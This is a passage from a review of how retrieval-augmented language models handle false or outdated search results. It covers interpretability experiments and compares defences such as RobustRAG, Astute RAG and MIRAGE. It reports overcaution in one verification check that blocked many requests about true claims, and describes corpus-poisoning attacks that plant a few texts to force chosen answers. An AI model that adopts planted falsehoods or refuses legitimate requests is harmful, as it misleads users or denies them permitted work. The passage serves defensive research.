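Kawada and Kellis could tell from the models' internal states alone whether a suggestion had the right last digit. Their method was 84% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B and 75% on Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 47% by chance. They then strengthened or weakened this internal signal while the model was answering. Gemma's adoption rate went from 37% at one extreme to 53% at the other, while Llama's hardly changed.

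Llama therefore contained information that could have helped it reject some wrong answers, but changing that information didn't change its decisions. A developer who finds an error signal inside a model can't assume that the model uses it. But this signal concerned only the last digit, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama had recognised the whole answer as wrong.

The model's opinion of a suggestion was no better at predicting whether it would adopt it. In a test with 60 problems, Llama called the wrong suggestion correct 58 times when asked before answering, but adopted it only 28 times. The researchers then altered its internal state so that it adopted none. It still called 58 suggestions correct when asked before answering, but called all 60 incorrect when asked afterwards, so its later verdict had followed its answer. Like the credibility ratings that Wan and colleagues collected,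 a model's stated opinion can be a poor predictor of what it does with a claim.

In the same test, the researchers divided Llama's internal state into a part closely tied to words the model might say and the rest. Changing the first part had no effect on adoption, while changing the rest eliminated it. But when they divided the state by another method, both parts affected adoption. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model stores its decisions separately from what it can report.

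Most of these internal experiments tested one or two small models on 60 to 200 arithmetic problems. A false passage spreads its claim over many sentences, so it may not affect the answer by the same route as a single number. In linear equations, where the answer is longer and the model can read earlier copies of it, blocking the original suggestion had much less effect.

### Correct pages that models fail to use

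Models can also make the opposite mistake and keep an old answer when a search has found a newer one. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this with 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as football transfers, company leaders and drug labels. They tested six open-weight configurations and GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

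In August 2026, Luna answered yes when asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. It had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

Such errors were the exception. Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with its own web search. When every model received the same ten search results for each fact, each answered between 85.8% and 95.4% of open questions correctly. Models therefore usually adopted the correction, which fits the high adoption rates for true passages in laboratory tests.

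Many answers came from the short extracts in the search results. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its own searches. With the shared results, that rate ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Across the models, 6.4% of answers given without opening a page were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited an opened page. Differences between the models could explain part of this gap, since qwen3-8b opened the fewest pages and was the least accurate.

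A smaller experiment shows more directly that access to the page matters. The researchers checked how often models endorsed an outdated claim about a player's club when they had to find his Wikipedia page themselves, and when the page was already in the prompt:

| Model | Had to find the page | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
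| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

The first two models failed mainly because they hadn't read the right page. But when qwen3-8b was given the page, it still made half as many errors as without it. In another task, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, and repeating the full question after each opened page fixed 41 of 157 failures. The question may have had less influence when a long page separated it from the answer.

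Citations made some of these errors harder to notice. In one set of open questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. A reader who saw a link to a reliable site would have had little reason to suspect a mistake unless they opened it.

Walters and colleagues also looked at which club scored higher at each layer in three of the models. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the end. When gemma-4-31b failed, the old club stayed ahead. On average, the page raised the new club's score in these failures, but it lowered the old club's score much less than in the successes. Kawada and Kellis had likewise found that a suggestion mainly promotes its own answer, so a strong competing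 answer can still win. Walters and colleagues observed the layers without altering them, so they can't say what caused the reversal.

In these failures, the old answer had support from the prompt as well as from training. The prompts for the layer test included a list of facts that named the old club, and the PayPal question stated the outdated claim. Some of the models that failed to accept a correction may therefore have been adopting a false statement that the user supplied.

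## 2024 to 2026: protecting systems that answer from unvetted text

A system that ignores the passages it is given can't be misled by false ones, but it also misses any corrections they contain. Whether adopting false passages or missing corrections does more harm depends on how reliable the passages are compared with the model's memory.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from memory, but a system always gives the passage's answer instead. The table assumes that the passages' errors are unrelated to the model's.

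| Passages right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Score when always following passages | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 19 | 4 | 95 | 99 |
| 60% of the time | 12 | 32 | 60 | 92 |

Ignoring the passages scores 80 in both cases. Always following them scores 15 points higher in the first case and 20 points lower in the second. When the passages are good, a system that ignores them keeps 4 correct answers it would otherwise have lost but misses 19 corrections. A system that picked the right side in every conflict would get the best possible score.

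An attacker can make the passages retrieved for a particular question unreliable by planting very little text. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that five planted texts per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

### Choosing the sources

One defence is to search only text that someone has already checked. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. One claim was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or reply that they didn't have enough information.

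The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines how often a model was right when it gave that rating and what share of the claims that deserved the rating received it. A perfect model would score 1.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 when checking claims from memory. The researchers then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine that best matched each claim. The best score was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

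However, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search placed the summary about the claim being checked among the top six 98% of the time. A model could therefore do well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that models mainly lack the right information and can reason well enough when given it. The test can't establish that they reason well enough, because they didn't have to work out a rating from the evidence. It does show that models readily adopt a correct verdict, but they might adopt an incorrect one just as readily.

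Ordinary web search gave mixed results. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, which was most of the gain the database produced. But PolitiFact's articles were also online, and GPT-4o linked to the exact article in 46% of its answers. The Gemini models hardly ever cited a page and did worse with search than without it. Models designed for extended reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard ones.

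A curated collection also covers only what its editors have had time to add. Most of the tested claims were old enough to have a published fact-check, but a new rumour may fall into a data void. A system that searches only the collection must then decline to answer or rely on the model's memory. If the collection contains an error, the system has no other source to check it against.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of requiring a system to confirm claims with reliable sources. They collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false and asked models to write articles presenting these claims as true. In one experiment, their system first searched for the claim, kept up to five documents and discarded any from sites on a list of unreliable sources. A model then judged whether the remaining documents supported the claim, and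 the system was supposed to write the article only if they did.

This check reduced false articles by up to 53%. But it also blocked many requests for articles about true claims, though Llama-3.3-70B had fulfilled nearly all such requests without the check. The researchers attributed this to ambiguous or incomplete search results, which the system tended to treat as evidence against a claim. The check was most accurate on claims about the United States and did poorly in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little text online.

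The reduction came from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the list of unreliable sites contributed. Writing an article on request is also a different task from answering a question, but a question-answering system with the same rule would make a similar mistake. It would keep an outdated answer from memory whenever the search found only one clear report of the change.

### Telling the model about the sources

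A system can also keep doubtful pages and tell the model who published them. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, compared this approach with two ways of favouring reliable publishers during the search. Their dataset, CONFACT, includes 611 yes-or-no questions made from fact-checked claims, each with Google results that GPT-4 judged to be conflicting. One claim was that Paul Pogba had retired from international football because of Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search results included opposing pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency.

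The researchers took their reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. They tried three methods:

- Source filtering discards pages from outlets with low ratings before the system selects passages.
- Credibility weighting adds a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, and the model receives the passages with the highest totals.
- Added source background leaves the selection unchanged but places a description of the publisher beside each passage.

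The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Source filtering | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Credibility weighting | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Added source background | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

The background helped all three models by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Filtering made almost no difference, possibly because it could remove pages only from rated outlets. Weighting reduced accuracy by 2.5 to 3.6 points. Ge and colleagues attribute this drop to high credibility scores pushing out more useful evidence, since a reputable outlet's passage may not address the question.

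Yao and colleagues got better results by favouring authoritative pages, but they deliberately mixed high and low authority scores, which probably gave authority more influence than it has in ordinary search results.

Ge and colleagues describe gains of five to ten points from source information. But when the prompt was otherwise the same, adding source background raised accuracy on these questions by at most about four points, including in a version that used model-written descriptions for unrated outlets. Asking the models to reason before answering had a larger but inconsistent effect. Without any source information, it raised Llama's accuracy by six points and lowered Qwen2's by the same amount.

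Accuracy is also a poor measure here because the right answer to 486 of the 611 questions is "No". A system that always answered "No" would score 79.5%, more than nearly every entry in the table. The researchers also had each model answer from one passage at a time and took a majority vote of the answers. This method scored 79.5 to 79.9%, but its macro F1 was about 46 out of 100, so it must have avoided most false claims by rejecting almost every claim, including nearly all the true ones.

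Background information about publishers lets a model favor one reliable publisher over several unreliable ones, which a simple vote can't do. If the only page available is false, a warning about its publisher can justify declining to answer, but it doesn't supply the right answer. The model may also give too little weight to a true correction on an unrated or badly rated site.

People also find publishers hard to judge. Ge and colleagues had annotators rate the credibility of the sources. The annotators rated about 70% of the misleading sources as trustworthy when Media Bias/Fact Check considered them unreliable.

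### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, a defence that needs no information about publishers. An ordinary system puts all the passages into one context, where a single false passage can determine the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the most common answer.

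Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and an attacker wants the answer to be Mount Fuji. With five passages, the votes would be:

| False passages | Votes for Everest | Votes for Fuji | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Everest |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Everest |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Everest |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Fuji |

The vote still returns "Everest" despite two false passages because they can add only two votes for Fuji, however persuasive they are. This assumes that the model answers "Everest" from each of the three true passages. If one of them doesn't mention the height of mountains, the model may reply "I don't know", which leaves the vote tied at two to two.

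The guarantee accounts for this. It holds if the leading answer among the true passages is ahead of the next by more votes than there are false passages. With two false passages and three votes for Everest, the lead of three is large enough. With three false passages, the lead is only two, which is too small.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each reply and counts each keyword at most once per reply. It discards the rare ones, then has the model answer the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. With the settings for short answers, if all ten passages produce a reply, RobustRAG removes any keyword that appears in only one reply, so a single false passage can't introduce a new name. An alternative version builds the answer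 token by token, combining the predictions the model makes from each passage.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages from Google, one of them false. On 100 multiple-choice questions, they could guarantee correct answers to 69% with Llama 2 7B and 71% with Mistral 7B, whatever the attacker wrote and wherever the false passage ranked. On questions with short free-text answers, the guarantee covered 26 to 38%. The guarantee covered fewer questions as they allowed more false passages, and none when five of the ten were false.

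These percentages describe the test questions. To calculate them, the researchers needed the true passages and the right answers, which a deployed system doesn't have, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee covers a particular answer.

RobustRAG also did well against actual attacks, including on questions its guarantee did not cover. On recent news questions, planted text made an ordinary system with Mistral give the attacker's answer 80% of the time. RobustRAG reduced this to 11–15%, depending on how it combined the answers. Accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 56–72%.

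The method took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Without an attack, it usually had little effect on short answers, though one version lowered Mistral's accuracy on the news questions from 69% to 62%. Biographies got worse by a larger margin, with Mistral's quality score falling from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2. Reading passages separately also makes it hard to answer a question that needs facts from two passages. Grouping passages would help, but one false passage could then spoil a whole group.

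RobustRAG works well when the passages are right and the model's memory is wrong, because it doesn't count the model's remembered answer as a separate vote. Mistral answered 8% of the news questions correctly without passages, and 71% with the keyword version of RobustRAG and no attack. But when the only passage is false, there are no other votes against its answer. A false page that six websites reproduce can also receive six votes. The fine-tuning that Schuster and colleagues used against repetition wouldn't prevent this, because RobustRAG counts the votes outside the model.

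### Bringing the model's memory into the comparison

When most of the retrieved text is false, the model's own knowledge may be the best remaining evidence. *Astute RAG* (2024) uses it without further training. An appendix to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Before seeing any documents, the model writes one or more passages containing what it remembers about the question.
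2. The system labels these passages as internal and the retrieved ones as external. The model groups passages that agree, identifies conflicts and removes irrelevant or unreliable material, and can repeat this step several times.
3. The model produces an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable one. It considers where the information came from, how many passages support it, whether internal and external passages agree, how thorough they are and how confident it is.

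Astute RAG beat the alternatives in its own experiments at every level of retrieval quality. Because the model also draws on a passage it writes from memory, it can still answer correctly even if every retrieved passage is false. But when its memory is wrong, that passage can contradict correct retrieved text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* measured a preference for machine-written text, which could give the model's own passage an unfair advantage.

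Astute RAG can also fail when a web page contains one of the model's typical mistakes. The passage the model writes from memory may contain the same mistake, and Astute RAG would treat the match as confirmation.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* proposes a different method, MADAM-RAG, and a test set, RAMDocs. MADAM-RAG assigns each document to a separate model agent. The agents debate their answers, and an aggregator combines the results. An agent with a true document can challenge the others, but agents with false documents can outnumber it, and each round of debate requires more model calls.

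### Removing doubtful claims before the model answers

Models often adopt answers that they reject when asked to check them, so asking a model to be careful may not be enough. Two methods from 2026 use the result of a check to decide which text the model receives.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect systems answering questions that take several steps. To find where the producer of *The Cardinal* was born, for example, a system must first identify the producer. If it accepts a false statement that he was Martin Ransohoff, it will look up the wrong man's birthplace and answer incorrectly, even if the page it finds is accurate.

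ReliableRAG breaks every document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The Cardinal; producer; Otto Preminger". Before anyone asks a question, a language model gives each statement a credibility score. When a question arrives, the system combines this score with the statement's relevance and keeps the best-scoring statements. A model adds them one at a time to several chains of reasoning, and the system keeps the chains to which the model assigns the highest confidence. After each step, the system searches again using the chain so far. It then answers from the completed chains.

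Jiang and colleagues report that their method gets better results than existing ones on three sets of multi-step questions with false text added. It needs no training, but a model must process every document in advance, score every statement and then choose among statements at each step.

Scoring statements one by one helps when most of the text is false, because repeating a claim doesn't by itself make it more credible. But the scoring model presumably relies largely on what it learned in training. If the only available text is false and concerns an unfamiliar subject, the model may have no basis for giving it a low score. If the model learned a fact that is now outdated, it may give a low score to the correction.

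*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for agreement between websites. The method treats each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim. It pairs claims that come from different passages and share enough words, and a small language model classifies whether one supports or contradicts the other. The system also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims.

It then removes claims until the rest are reasonably consistent, favouring those with support from several passages. Website quality and relevance count for less. Two tests decide whether the system uses the remaining claims at all. They must come from enough different websites, and the following ratio must be low enough:

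contradiction ratio = contradicting pairs / (supporting pairs + contradicting pairs)

If the claims pass both tests, the model receives only those claims and must cite them. Otherwise, the system discards all the retrieved text and the model answers from memory.

Suppose two websites date the opening of a bridge to 1932 and a third dates it to 1937. The first two support each other and contradict the third, so the system would probably remove the 1937 date. If the three dates were 1931, 1934 and 1937, none would have support, and the model would answer from memory. But if all three websites gave the same wrong date, they would support one another, and the system could accept that date.

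### Six methods on the same questions

Eletter and colleagues compared MIRAGE with earlier defences on four sets of questions that call for long answers. They retrieved 20 passages per question and had GPT-4o-mini write false versions, changing as little as possible. Some had a different date or name, and others reversed a claim, presented true facts misleadingly or included invented details.

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average scores out of 100. The scores reflect how many of an answer's claims another model could support with evidence.

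| Method | Half the passages false | All the passages false |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| MADAM-RAG | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

Only MIRAGE did better than ignoring the passages. With GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the comparison, it raised the score from 54.4 to 80.5 when half the passages were false and from 37.7 to 73.7 when all of them were. It didn't reduce the score on unaltered passages for any of the five models tested.

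RobustRAG's poor result is unsurprising because its guarantee doesn't hold when half the passages are false, and it already had more trouble with long answers. It did beat ordinary RAG with Qwen3-8B, by about 12 points when half the passages were false and 7 when all of them were.

The questions also favoured methods that fall back on memory, because GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9 without any passages. When all the passages were false, MIRAGE rejected the retrieved text for every question, so its score of 78.0 also came from memory. The extra two points probably reflect its prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid speculation. The same fallback would have produced few correct answers on Xiang and colleagues' news questions, which Mistral answered correctly from memory only 8% of the time.

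The false passages were also unusually easy to detect because GPT-4o-mini altered each one separately. Two passages would seldom have contained the same error, and the false claims tended to contradict each other. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the method may accept misinformation repeated across several sources. The Pravda network published the same stories on many websites, creating the kind of agreement that MIRAGE checks for.

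The researchers set the thresholds for the two tests using a fifth of the questions from the same four sets. They excluded those questions from the results, but the thresholds may still suit this kind of false text better than others. In a check of 150 pairs, the model that compares claims recognised only 71% of those that people considered unsupported.

MIRAGE needs only one call to the main language model per question, but comparing claims and searching for counter-evidence require additional computation. It also rejects some good evidence. When the passages were unaltered, it discarded the retrieved text for 12.8% of questions.

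How much these rejections lower accuracy depends on how often the model's memory is right. Suppose the passages are right 95% of the time, and the questions whose passages are rejected are typical of the rest. If memory is right on 80% of questions, the overall score falls from 95% to about 93%. If memory is right on only 10%, the best result in Lai and Huang's test of recent events, the score falls to about 84%.

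The method requires several websites to agree, so it is particularly likely to disregard a single reliable page. This protects users from an isolated false page, such as the invented hot-dog ranking, but it could also hide a true announcement that only one organisation has published. In both cases, the fallback prompt instructs the model to state its uncertainty and explain what it would need to verify an answer. A model with no memory of the subject can at best say that it doesn't know.
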